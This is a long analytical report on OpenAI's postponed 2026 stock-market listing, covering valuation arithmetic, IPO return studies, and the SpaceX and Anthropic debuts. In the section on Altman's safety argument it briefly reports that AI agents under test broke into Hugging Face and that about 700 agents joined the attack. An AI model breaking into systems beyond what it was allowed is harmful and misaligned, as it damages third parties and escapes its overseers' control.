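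Anthropic's multiple of 20.5 is too low for a fair comparison, because its revenue includes its cloud partners' cut. Rolfes corrects for this by removing 30% of the revenue, which raises the multiple to about 29. That may be too much, since Anthropic reportedly pays its partners only 16% of what it earns through them. At multiples of 20.5 to 29, OpenAI would have been worth roughly $500 billion to $730 billion on the $25 billion of revenue that Rolfes used in July, and $1.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion on $50 billion in the fall. By this comparison, the $1 trillion target was well above what OpenAI's revenue supported when the September plan leaked, but revenue had grown enough to support it by the time the company dropped the plan.

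### Working backwards from 2030

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and OpenAI's free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. Investors who buy at a $1 trillion price at the end of 2026 then need the company to be worth $1.46 trillion four years later. Under the formula for T, that requires free cash flow of about $100 billion in 2030. In July OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion for that year, so it would have to turn 28% of its revenue into free cash flow.

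Only the most profitable large technology companies earn a 28% profit margin. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, so a 28% profit margin would have left it 11 cents per dollar of revenue for research, sales and staff.

The forecast also assumes that revenue will grow 77% a year from $36 billion in 2026. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

| Yearly growth, 2026 to 2030 | Revenue in 2030 | Margin needed for $1 trillion | Value today at a 28% margin |
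|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $350 billion | 28% | $1 trillion |
| 60% | $236 billion | 42% | $670 billion |
| 50% | $182 billion | 55% | $520 billion |
| 40% | $138 billion | 72% | $400 billion |

If growth slows to 60%, the company is worth a third less. The other assumptions matter nearly as much. If investors want a return of 12% a year because the company is risky, OpenAI would need a margin of 39% to justify the price, even if the forecast comes true. But growth of 3% from 2031 is a pessimistic assumption for a company that has just grown by 77% a year. If OpenAI's cash flow grew by 20% a year until 2035, a margin of 14% in 2030 would be enough. The calculation also leaves out the cash OpenAI expects to burn before then, which makes $1 trillion look somewhat easier to justify than it is.

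Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, did a similar calculation for the $852 billion valuation, using the same 10% and 3% rates. He found that OpenAI would need free cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030, on revenue of $380 billion to $700 billion. That is about as much cash as the $1 trillion price requires in the calculation above, mainly because he discounts over five years instead of four. He thought OpenAI's first-quarter results pointed to 2030 revenue of only $90 billion to $120 billion, a third or less of what the price required. This now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI's annualized revenue was already $50 billion by the fall. But his main point was that the price made sense only if OpenAI's own forecast, or something close to it, came true, and that still holds.

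### How earlier IPOs performed

Much of the doubt in May about OpenAI's debut came from the work of Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has tracked American IPOs since 1980. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) covers 9,181 of them up to 2023. The three-year returns below start from the closing price on the first day, so they leave out the first-day gain. The last column shows each return minus that of the whole stock market over the same period.

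| Companies | IPOs | First-day gain | Three-year return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | 18.9% | 19.4% | −20.2 points |
| Sales under $100 million | 5,168 | 23.3% | 5.8% | −33.7 points |
| Sales over $100 million | 4,013 | 13.4% | 36.9% | −2.8 points |
| Sales over $1 billion | 835 | 9.6% | 32.2% | −1.8 points |
| Unprofitable | 3,874 | 26.6% | −0.6% | −30.5 points |
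| Profitable | 5,307 | 13.3% | 34.0% | −12.7 points |
| Unprofitable, sales over $100 million | 1,011 | 18.5% | 26.6% | −2.3 points |
| Profitable, sales over $100 million | 3,002 | 11.6% | 40.3% | −3.0 points |

Unprofitable companies did much worse than profitable ones overall, but most of the unprofitable ones were small. Among companies with more than $100 million in sales, the two groups trailed the market by almost the same amount, so OpenAI's losses were a weaker reason for doubt than they seemed. According to Ritter, unprofitable technology companies with sales above $100 million beat the market by 11 percentage points on average, but that average excludes the IPOs of 1999 and 2000, when prices were closest to OpenAI's.

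A high price relative to sales is a better reason for doubt. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* looks at companies with at least $100 million in sales. Those that traded above 40 times sales rose 93.6% on the first day, then lost 44.8% over three years and trailed the market by 58.5 points. Those below 5 times sales trailed it by only 1.3 points.

The group above 40 times sales probably includes many companies that passed that level only because their shares soared on the first day. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) uses the offer price instead and finds 14 such companies among 4,110. Their shares rose an average of 35.4% on the first day, and 12 of the 14 trailed the market over the next three years. OpenAI would have joined this group in September, at 47 times sales. In early 2027, with about $35 billion of sales for 2026, a $1 trillion price would be 29 times sales and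 a $1.25 trillion price would be 36 times. Waiting takes OpenAI out of the group with the worst record, though 14 companies are too few to show that the danger starts at exactly 40.

OpenAI's shares would probably have risen on the first day whatever the company was worth. Currency reports that companies that floated 10% of their shares or less gained an average of 32.4% on the first day, compared with 7.6% for those that floated more than 40%. Raising $60 billion at a $1 trillion valuation would have meant floating 6% of OpenAI's shares.

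### The largest listings

Two analyses of very large IPOs appeared in the week after the reports of 20 May. Both were mainly about SpaceX but named OpenAI as a company likely to follow it. *SpaceX IPO Is a Game You Should Play at Your Own Risk* (Wolf, 2026), a Barron's cover story, counted 36 American companies that had listed at a value of $15 billion or more. Since their first day's close, only nine had beaten the S&P 500 and only 17 had made investors any money. *SpaceX debut draws a crowd* (2026), in The Star, carried a Reuters analysis of the 50 most highly valued IPOs of the past five years. By 21 May, buyers at the offer price had gained 27% on average, while the S&P 500 had gained 53% over the same periods. The index did better in about three-quarters of cases.

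*Unpacking an OpenAI IPO*, by the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures, gives a similar figure for technology companies. Those that listed at $10 billion or more in the decade to 2025 were typically 32% below their IPO price after one year and had not recovered after two years.

These samples overlap, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The Reuters period also begins in 2021, when technology companies were listing at high prices shortly before the market fell. Counting winners also leaves out how much each one gained. Google, one of Wolf's 36 companies, has risen about 15,500%. Someone who put the same amount into each of the 36 would have more than quadrupled their money even if the other 35 had gone bankrupt. But that gain took more than twenty years, and few people can identify such a company in advance.

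Critics and supporters could both cite recent AI and technology listings. The design software company Figma sold shares at $33 in July 2025, and they nearly quadrupled on the first day. By May 2026, investors' fears that AI would make Figma's product less valuable had pushed the shares 35% below the offer price, a loss of more than 80% for anyone who had bought near the first-day high.

The AI chipmaker Cerebras listed on 14 May 2026, less than a week before the OpenAI reports, valued at $55 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026). A week later its shares were 52% above the offer price but 27% below their first-day peak, so buyers' returns depended on whether they could get shares at the offer price. Two chip designers that listed earlier had risen much more, with Arm up about 400% since 2023 and Astera Labs up more than 700% since 2024.

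Demand for newly listed shares was strong. In the week of the OpenAI reports, Renaissance Capital's index of recently listed companies rose 8.2%, while the S&P 500 rose 0.9%. Such demand is a good reason for a company to sell shares, but it doesn't necessarily make them a good investment.

This history includes no companies of OpenAI's size. Before SpaceX, the only company to list at $1 trillion or more was the Saudi state oil company Aramco, which listed in Saudi Arabia at $1.7 trillion in 2019. The largest American company at its debut was Facebook in 2012. Wolf values it at $81 billion and GamesBeat's *How mega IPOs could take all the money away from smaller IPOs* at $104 billion, probably depending on whether employees' stock options are counted. The largest technology company at its debut before 2026 was Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, at about $175 billion. Its shares had doubled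 by May 2026, while the S&P 500 had returned over 300%.

OpenAI's target was nearly six times the value of the largest technology debut then on record, and SpaceX and Anthropic have since traded at that scale for only a few months. A company worth $1 trillion also has less room to grow than Facebook did. Facebook's shares have risen roughly fifteenfold since their first day of trading, and the same gain would make OpenAI worth about $15 trillion.

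### PitchBook's score

In his July note for PitchBook, Rolfes gave OpenAI 4.53 out of 10 on what he calls AI Business Quality. He grades a company in five categories and takes a weighted average. In June, when OpenAI's total was 4.8, the grades were:

| Category | Weight | Grade | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 5 | Whether customers stay and spend more |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 4 | Annualized revenue per dollar raised from investors |
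| Governance | 20% | 4 | Whether the corporate structure helps or hinders a listing |
| Moat | 20% | 6 | How well the business can hold off competitors |
| Computing independence | 15% | 5 | Control over chips and data centers |

The choice of weights has little effect on OpenAI's total. All of OpenAI's grades lie between 4 and 6, so any weighted total does too, and equal weights give exactly 4.8 again. No choice of weights could have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic either, because Anthropic led in four categories of Rolfes's March grades and tied in the fifth.

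The result depends on grades that are largely Rolfes's judgment. In March he gave Databricks a 9 for capital efficiency when it had 16 cents of annualized revenue per dollar raised. OpenAI had the same 16 cents in June and got a 4. He also considers margins and the path to profit, where Databricks is far ahead, but readers cannot check how he gets a five-point gap from that. The second decimal place in 4.53 doesn't mean much either. The fall from 4.8 is about what OpenAI would lose if its grade in one category dropped by one point.

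Rolfes then divides each company's valuation by its score, which gives $188 billion per point for OpenAI and $118 billion for Anthropic. He concludes that investors were paying about 60% more for the weaker business. But this method makes large companies look expensive just for being large, because scores are capped at 10 while valuations have no limit. By the same measure, the cheapest of the five companies he covers is Safe Superintelligence, a research lab with no revenue, at $14 billion per point.

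At least one of the grades would probably be higher now. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion is about 26 cents per dollar raised, up from 14 cents in July and level with Rolfes's adjusted July figure for Anthropic. The grades are still useful as a list of what a prospectus would have to cover, especially how much existing business customers increase their spending each year, which OpenAI has never published.

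David Yakobovitch's doubts about the $1 trillion valuation are more telling because his firm, DataPower Capital, owns part of OpenAI and would profit from a high price. In Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, he called the valuation "probably the toughest pill to swallow right now", though he thought OpenAI could still reach it after listing at a lower price.

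## Competition with SpaceX and Anthropic to list

If OpenAI had listed in September, it would have been the second of three very large companies to go public in 2026, after SpaceX on 12 June and before Anthropic on 19 November. The share prices of SpaceX and Anthropic are the best evidence of what investors might have paid for OpenAI.

### Why the order might matter

Underwriters price a company by comparing it with similar listed ones, and no large AI lab was listed before November. The first to list would therefore have unusual influence over how investors valued the next. Lise Buyer, a partner at the IPO advisory firm Class V Group, told Morningstar that the first company "gets to define 'the playing field'", including which measures of success count. Its competitor then has to accept those measures or explain why investors should treat it differently.

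OpenAI ran into this problem in September, before either lab had listed, when it gave investors a revenue figure calculated by Anthropic's method.

The first company to list also reaches investors who haven't yet bought shares in a similar company. Many funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so a manager who already owns a lot of Anthropic may have little room for OpenAI. Morningstar expected that listing first would help Anthropic hire people and buy other companies, because it could pay with publicly traded shares. Business customers might also trust it more once they could read its accounts.

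The second company to list can see what price investors accepted for the first and learn from its difficulties. But fund managers will also compare the second company with the first one's audited accounts, so they will know before the roadshow starts if the first has better margins. If the first company's shares have fallen since it listed, investors will probably offer less for the second.

Listing first can also look like a sign of weakness. A company has more reason to list before its rival if its accounts are worse, because investors can't yet compare the two. Fund managers who reason this way will be suspicious of a company that hurries to list. OpenAI was open to that suspicion because it had missed revenue targets and, by 1 June, Anthropic's private valuation had passed its own.

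The argument that weaker companies hurry to list seems unconvincing once a prospectus is public, because investors of any kind can then read the numbers instead of guessing from the timing. Companies also hurry for other reasons, such as high share prices. Contrary to the argument, Anthropic listed before OpenAI while growing much faster. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, advised Anthropic to ignore OpenAI's schedule and list when its models looked strong, so that investors would value the business rather than its place in the order of listings.

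### SpaceX

SpaceX builds rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, whose chatbot competes with ChatGPT. Investors who wanted shares in an AI developer could therefore buy SpaceX in June without waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, the same day as the reports about OpenAI. Its revenue rose 33% to $18.7 billion in 2025, and it lost $4.9 billion, according to ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026).

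News reports give two figures for the money SpaceX raised, $75 billion and $85 billion. The company first sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its underwriters also had an option to buy another 15%, which is common in large IPOs. Underwriters sell these extra shares to investors at the start. If the price falls, they buy shares back on the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option to buy the shares from the company at the offer price.

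SpaceX's share price rose, and the banks used their option to buy all 83.3 million extra shares. That brought the offering's total to $85.7 billion, according to Anadolu Agency's *SpaceX'in halka arz büyüklüğü ek satış opsiyonuyla 85,7 milyar dolara ulaştı* (2026). Fortune's figure of $85 billion therefore includes the extra shares.

The offer price valued SpaceX at about $1.76 trillion, or 94 times its 2025 sales. OpenAI's $1 trillion target was 47 times its sales over the past year, and OpenAI was growing much faster. SpaceX's IPO showed that investors would pay an extremely high price for a money-losing company, though its rockets and satellites make it a poor comparison for OpenAI.

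SpaceX's shares closed their first day at $161.11, according to HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). Ruwitch (2026) also reported a 19% gain for NPR in *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*. Within four days of the IPO, the shares reached $225, two-thirds above the offer price. By then SpaceX was the world's fifth-largest company by market value, according to ABC News' *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why* (2026).

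After rising, SpaceX's shares briefly fell to $147.11 on 23 June, below their first-day close, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* (Combs, 2026). On 15 July they dropped to $134, below the offer price for the first time, according to *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

Dominic Pappalardo of Morningstar Wealth told ABC News that only about 5% of SpaceX's shares were available to the public, so a burst of enthusiasm pushed the price very high, and it dropped when the enthusiasm faded. Reuters also mentioned worries about rising interest rates and debt-funded AI spending. SpaceX had sold $25 billion of bonds in June, within weeks of raising $85.7 billion from shareholders.

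By 7 August SpaceX's shares had risen about 18% in five trading days and were close to the offer price again, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Stock Surges After Share Unlock Puts Investors to the Test* (2026). They must therefore have been around $115 at the end of July, about 15% below the offer price. In November SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion. If its share count had barely changed, that was roughly $149 a share, 11% above the offer price but a third below the peak.

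### Anthropic

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 after disputes over its strategy and AI safety, and founded Anthropic the next year, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). On 1 June, Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing for a stock market listing. Private investors had just valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time.

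Deutscher reported that Anthropic's public filing showed revenue 1,127% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Revenue for the quarter was about $17 billion, which implies about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had $6.2 billion of debt.

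Anthropic had also signed leases and other deals that committed it to spend $900 billion on computing, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Its draft in late September had shown $518 billion, so it either signed large new contracts that fall or began including more contracts in the total. The $70 billion alone was slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, needed a great deal of outside money.

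Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most $64 billion. Several of its investors doubted that it could reach the $1.5 trillion valuation it wanted, and one reportedly suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. Investors ended up buying 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares for $2 billion, so Anthropic itself received about $79 billion before fees.

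CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic's IPO a record, but compares it with SpaceX's $75 billion, which excludes the banks' option to buy extra shares. With that option included, SpaceX raised more than Anthropic. If Anthropic's banks have the usual 15% option and use all of it, Anthropic will have raised about $93 billion and will hold the record whether or not SpaceX's option is counted.

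Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17, 17% above it, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). The shares fell 13% from their opening price by the end of the day.

Some investors had advised against buying. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, Krudy (2026) quotes Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who considered the valuation "too rich for our tastes". The fund manager Ken Fisher said that investors often get a better chance to buy long after a company lists. In this case the chance came within a week, when the shares fell below $83, according to Fortune. By 4 December, however, they stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. At that price, about $120 a share, Anthropic is worth roughly $2.2 trillion.

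| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |
| Value at the offer price | $1.76 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Money raised | $85.7 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Part of the company sold | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| First-day gain | 19% | 17% |
| First fall below the offer price | After about five weeks | Within a week |
| Latest value | $1.95 trillion (19 November) | $2.2 trillion (4 December) |

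Both companies could have charged more for their shares. Based on first-day gains, SpaceX missed out on $14.5 billion, excluding the option, and Anthropic on $13.9 billion, each nearly three times what Visa missed out on in 2008. If OpenAI had raised $60 billion and its shares had risen by a similar percentage, it would have missed out on $10 billion or more. However, prices fell so soon afterwards that the first-day gains are weak evidence of what patient investors would have paid.

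### Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $10 billion, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was $70 billion instead of $50 billion, or 40% higher. If the gap was also 40% for the whole quarter, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion by that method.

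Even if all of Anthropic's sales had gone through partners, who take a cut of about 16%, the company would have kept $14.3 billion.

| How partner sales count | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In full | $17 billion | About $14 billion (estimate) |
| Without the partners' cut | $14.3 billion to $17 billion (estimate) | $10 billion |

Anthropic was ahead by either method. The first row is probably the fairer comparison, because OpenAI seems to leave out more than its partners' cut, which makes its $10 billion look too small. By that comparison, Anthropic led by about 20%.

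The difference in growth was much larger. OpenAI's revenue averaged $4.4 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025, so its third-quarter revenue had somewhat more than doubled in a year. Anthropic's was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, when it was a much smaller company than OpenAI.

Investors nevertheless paid about the same for a dollar of revenue from either company in November. Anthropic's offer price valued it at 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Private investors agreed that month to value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which was also 22 times, using the $14 billion estimate. By 4 December Anthropic was trading at 32 times, a multiple that would value OpenAI at about $1.8 trillion. OpenAI's bankers will probably make this comparison in 2027, and fund managers will probably answer that a slower-growing company deserves a lower multiple.

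### Whether three offerings could exhaust demand

When OpenAI announced its filing, The Next Web's *OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO* (2026) asked whether there would be enough investor demand for all three companies. It warned that if demand weakened, the last company to file would suffer most from having waited.

SpaceX and Anthropic raised $167 billion between them, and the $60 billion that OpenAI had considered would have brought the total to $227 billion. By Renaissance Capital's count, all American IPOs together raised about $142 billion in 2021, the record year until then, and about $44 billion in 2025.

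Yearly IPO totals are a poor measure of how much investors can spend, because they reflect how many companies chose to list, and few did in 2025. Investors can also sell other shares to pay for new ones. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia alone were worth $12.5 trillion in November, and $227 billion is less than 2% of that.

Events after June also suggest that demand was deep. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July, more than any company had raised before 2026. Four months later, Anthropic increased its offering and sold it above the planned range. If SpaceX had used up most of the available money, Anthropic would more likely have had to cut its price.

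Anthropic also managed this in a bad market. American share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day it listed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Some investors may have contributed to the fall by selling other technology shares to buy Anthropic's. But this can't have been the main cause, because investors had many other worries, including the ouster of Nvidia's chief executive and the prospect of stricter AI laws.

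Small floats made the offerings easier to absorb. SpaceX and Anthropic each sold only about 5% of their shares, and OpenAI would have sold about 6% by raising $60 billion at a $1 trillion valuation. The remaining shares reach the market later, as lock-up agreements expire. The SpaceX and Anthropic shares not sold in the IPOs are worth roughly $3.9 trillion at the companies' latest values. If their owners sold 5% of them, buyers would need about $195 billion, more than the two IPOs raised. But not all of these owners are eager to sell. Musk, for example, would weaken his control of SpaceX by selling.

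SpaceX let insiders sell their shares in stages, starting soon after its first quarterly results in early August. The share price rose on 6 August, the first day that many of them could sell, according to ABC News' *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get chance to sell* (2026). Investors had known the date for weeks, so those who feared a fall had probably sold already, which would also help explain the low price at the end of July.

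Share sales by Anthropic's insiders may be a bigger problem for OpenAI. If the insiders agreed to the usual 180-day lock-up, they can sell from 18 May 2027, possibly when OpenAI wants to list. OpenAI's employees and early investors would then add to the supply of shares about six months later.

### Index funds

Index funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index they follow, whatever the price. A newly listed company used to wait months before joining a major index. In 2026 Nasdaq changed its rules so that very large companies could join the Nasdaq 100, an index of big companies on its exchange, within weeks of listing. SpaceX joined in the week of 6 July, less than a month after its IPO.

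How much the funds have to buy depends on how an index weights a company with a small float. Suppose funds own 2% of every company in an index, and a newcomer has 5% of its shares on the market. If the index weights the newcomer by its full value, the funds need 2% of the whole company, which is 40% of the available shares. If it counts only the float, they need 2% of those shares, which hardly affects the price. An index provider can also choose a weight between the two.

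Faster entry into an index brings in index funds that would otherwise have bought much later, so it should help a company sell a large offering. But the funds pay for the shares by selling a little of everything else in the index. Other investors can also see the purchases coming. "People knew these index funds were going to have to buy," David Brown, a finance professor at the University of Arizona, told ABC News. Those investors could buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price.

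SpaceX's shares fell about 13% between joining the index and 15 July. Index funds had therefore bought at roughly $154, and people saving for retirement through them took the loss. This is only one case, and the shares had been falling since mid-June, but there is no sign here that index funds can keep a share price up for long.

Anthropic could join in mid-December on the same timetable. Some of the rise in its share price by 4 December may have come from investors buying before index funds do. If so, the price could fall again afterwards. Far more money tracks the S&P 500, which has traditionally required a record of profits, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had joined it by 19 November. OpenAI expects years of losses, so it would probably have had to wait too.

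### What OpenAI might have met in September

OpenAI could probably have raised $60 billion in September. Anthropic raised a third more than that two months later, when share prices were lower. By early August, SpaceX shares had recovered to about their offer price of $135, and the first release of insiders' shares had passed. Investors who had bought SpaceX near its peak had heavy losses, but the large institutions that buy most of an IPO had mostly paid the offer price and lost little or nothing.

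A $1 trillion valuation would have been harder to get. The latest results in OpenAI's prospectus would have been from its weak second quarter. At the 22 times revenue that investors later paid for Anthropic, OpenAI would have been worth about $590 billion on its second-quarter sales, or $830 billion if partner sales again added 40%. Even the higher figure is below the valuation investors paid in March, and it assumes the same multiple as Anthropic, which was growing much faster.

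The best argument for OpenAI to list before Anthropic was that investors in September would not have known Anthropic's price or seen its public accounts. They had just paid 94 times sales for SpaceX, and they might have valued the first AI lab they could invest in at $1 trillion. Listing first could have helped OpenAI sell its shares at a good price, but the buyers would soon have faced an unfavorable comparison. Anthropic's filing would have appeared within weeks and shown revenue growing twelvefold.

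OpenAI's shares would probably have risen on the first day and then swung widely, as SpaceX's and Anthropic's did. OpenAI would also have had to publish third-quarter results in November, the month when its revenue stopped growing and its forecast cash burn for the year rose to $45 billion. Even without such bad news, SpaceX's shares fell 40% from their peak in a month.

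## Why the listing was postponed, and the private money raised instead

OpenAI did not have to announce a delay because it had never announced a date for its listing. The expected date slipped over the summer through a message to staff, a newspaper report and a staff meeting, and in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. Altman, Friar and people close to the company gave different reasons for waiting, some of which fit the dates better than others.

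### What Friar and Altman disagreed about

As early as October 2025, Friar was telling associates that OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* cites a report in The Information on 5 April 2026 that Altman wanted to list as soon as the fourth quarter of 2026, although OpenAI would spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash. Friar had told some colleagues that the company would not be ready by then. Her reasons, as Zitron quotes them from The Information, were the "procedural and organizational work needed" and the risk from OpenAI's spending commitments.

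Zitron, the journalist who obtained OpenAI's 2025 accounts, also points out that Friar had not reported to Altman since August 2025. That is unusual for a finance chief preparing an IPO, but the arrangement began months before anyone reported a dispute, so it is weak evidence of one.

According to Notebookcheck, Reuters could not verify The Information's story, and Altman and Friar jointly called such reports "ridiculous". But around the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reporters Berber Jin and Corrie Driebusch wrote in a profile of Friar that she had privately suggested waiting until 2027, according to *OpenAI’s CFO Reportedly Wants to Delay the IPO from 2026 to 2027*. The disagreement was probably real, because the reports match what Friar had said in October and what she told staff in August, though the same colleague could have talked to both newsrooms.

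It was also fairly narrow, since the end of 2026 and the start of 2027 are only weeks apart. The main practical difference is in the accounts, because a prospectus used after mid-February must include audited results for the whole of 2026. Waiting would give investors nearly a full year of figures prepared under the chief accounting officer OpenAI had hired by January, and give Friar's staff time to practice closing the books on a listed company's schedule.

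### From "within the next year" to "not 2026"

Altman wrote to staff on Slack on 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its draft S-1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). He expected an IPO "within the next year" and said many things could make it "sooner or later in that range". The Information published parts of the message two days later, and OpenAI declined to comment when PYMNTS asked about it.

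Altman said OpenAI's need for money to build computing capacity could bring the listing forward, PYMNTS reported, while rapid progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build better AI, could push it back, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways". His range ran until June 2027, so a listing in spring 2027 would have been on schedule. Compared with reports in May that OpenAI hoped to list in September, his timeline looked like a delay, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* described it as one.

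The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Its sources were three people involved in the discussions, according to The Decoder. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one. He called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter".

In August Friar told a staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, took the remarks from CNBC, which got them from two people. Friar described the IPO as "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. She told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first. Her range extended to the end of 2027, about six months beyond the one Altman gave in June.

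Altman gave Fortune the interview on Friday 11 September, and Ma reported it the next day. When asked whether the listing would come in 2026 or 2027, Altman said, "I would say not 2026." *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that this was the first time anyone at OpenAI had confirmed the delay on the record. Altman now agreed with Friar on the year, but he gave safety as the reason.

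### Finances, markets and price

The table lists the four main reasons for waiting in the order in which the press first reported them.

| Reason to wait | First reported | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak finances and unfinished preparation | 5 April | Friar, according to unnamed colleagues |
| Unsettled markets, especially SpaceX's shares | 20 May | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times, and later OpenAI's advisers |
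| Self-improving AI, and later safety in general | 10 June | Altman, in his message to staff and then in the interview |
| A price below $1 trillion | 25 June | Three people involved in the discussions |

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI's finances were a problem. Rolfes wrote in April that the listing timeline was "the first casualty" of OpenAI's obligations to its suppliers. A prospectus for a September listing would have included results for the second quarter, when OpenAI lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. Dina reported that in the same quarter Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue for the first time and made a small operating profit. Some investors were also nervous about a run of executive departures. Altman wrote in July that OpenAI "did not have our best last 12 months ever", according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

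However, revenue was growing quickly by the time Altman ruled out a listing that year. On 8 September, three days before his interview, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualized revenue had risen 20% from June to July, and that revenue from business customers had risen 32%. Slow revenue growth therefore can't explain the September decision, which came even though Friar had said in August that fast growth could bring the listing forward. Unfinished preparation still might explain it, because higher sales don't speed up accounting work, and Brockman was still talking in November about when OpenAI would be ready.

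Market conditions explain what happened in June better than what happened in September. The Financial Times reported on 20 May that OpenAI's schedule might depend on how SpaceX's shares performed. That was more than three weeks before the shares began trading, so OpenAI did not invent the condition after they fell. By 25 June they had fallen by about a quarter, from $202 to $153, according to The Decoder. They were still 13% above the offer price, so the institutions that had bought in the IPO were ahead. The people with losses had bought later, and many were small investors. This fits the advisers' warning that such investors would show little enthusiasm for OpenAI.

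In September Altman did not mention the markets, although they were volatile again because of the war with Iran. The Nasdaq index set a record on 6 October, less than four weeks after the interview. OpenAI could not have known that, but the record suggests the market in early fall would not have prevented a listing.

Price is the best-supported explanation for June, since three sources told the Times about a specific choice Altman had made. It overlaps with the market explanation, because what investors will pay depends heavily on their mood. If the advisers included OpenAI's banks, their caution is easier to believe, because waiting would delay the banks' own fees.

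By mid-September private investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, which met Altman's minimum, but he still chose to wait. He may have doubted that stock market investors would pay as much, and OpenAI's weak second quarter gave him good reason to. He may also have raised his minimum, since OpenAI was by then telling investors that it was worth $1.5 trillion.

### Altman's safety argument

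Altman told Fortune that, with so much going on in AI safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report that Ma cites. He also suggested to Fortune that the leading AI companies might soon agree to slow down together.

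Altman linked the delay to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. He said the company had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure" for years because of moments like this one, when it might have to act against its shareholders' interests.

His case is stronger than a general claim that private companies behave better, because a company that seriously expects to decide soon whether to pause training its best models has a good reason to decide before it sells shares. Suppose OpenAI had been selling shares in October while discussing such a pause. Investors would have based the price on rapid growth, which a pause would cut. OpenAI could have warned them in the prospectus and accepted a lower price, or said little and faced lawsuits from the buyers if it did pause. Either way, every executive would have known that slowing down in the first months after the IPO would cost thousands of new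 shareholders money.

During an offering, lawyers would also have had to check his public statements for gun-jumping while he was trying to talk to competitors and governments about a joint slowdown.

The June message also supports Altman's case. In it, he named self-improving AI as a reason to stay private before the break-in at Hugging Face and more than two weeks before the Times reported a delay, so he did not invent this reason in September to cover for an embarrassing postponement.

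But the reason Altman gave in June was not clearly about safety. He wrote that there "might be good reasons to be a private company" while the technology was changing fast, and some of those reasons could be commercial. If OpenAI's models began to improve themselves, the company might become far more valuable, and its owners would regret selling 6% of it at $1 trillion. In the same message, he treated the need to raise money for computing as a reason to list sooner, and that money would pay for more powerful AI.

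The timing also makes it less likely that safety was the original cause. The people who told the Times in June about the delay cited price and markets. After the break-in, Friar still said that OpenAI might list before 2027, depending on growth. So in mid-August she still thought a 2026 listing was possible, although OpenAI may have learned more about the break-in afterwards.

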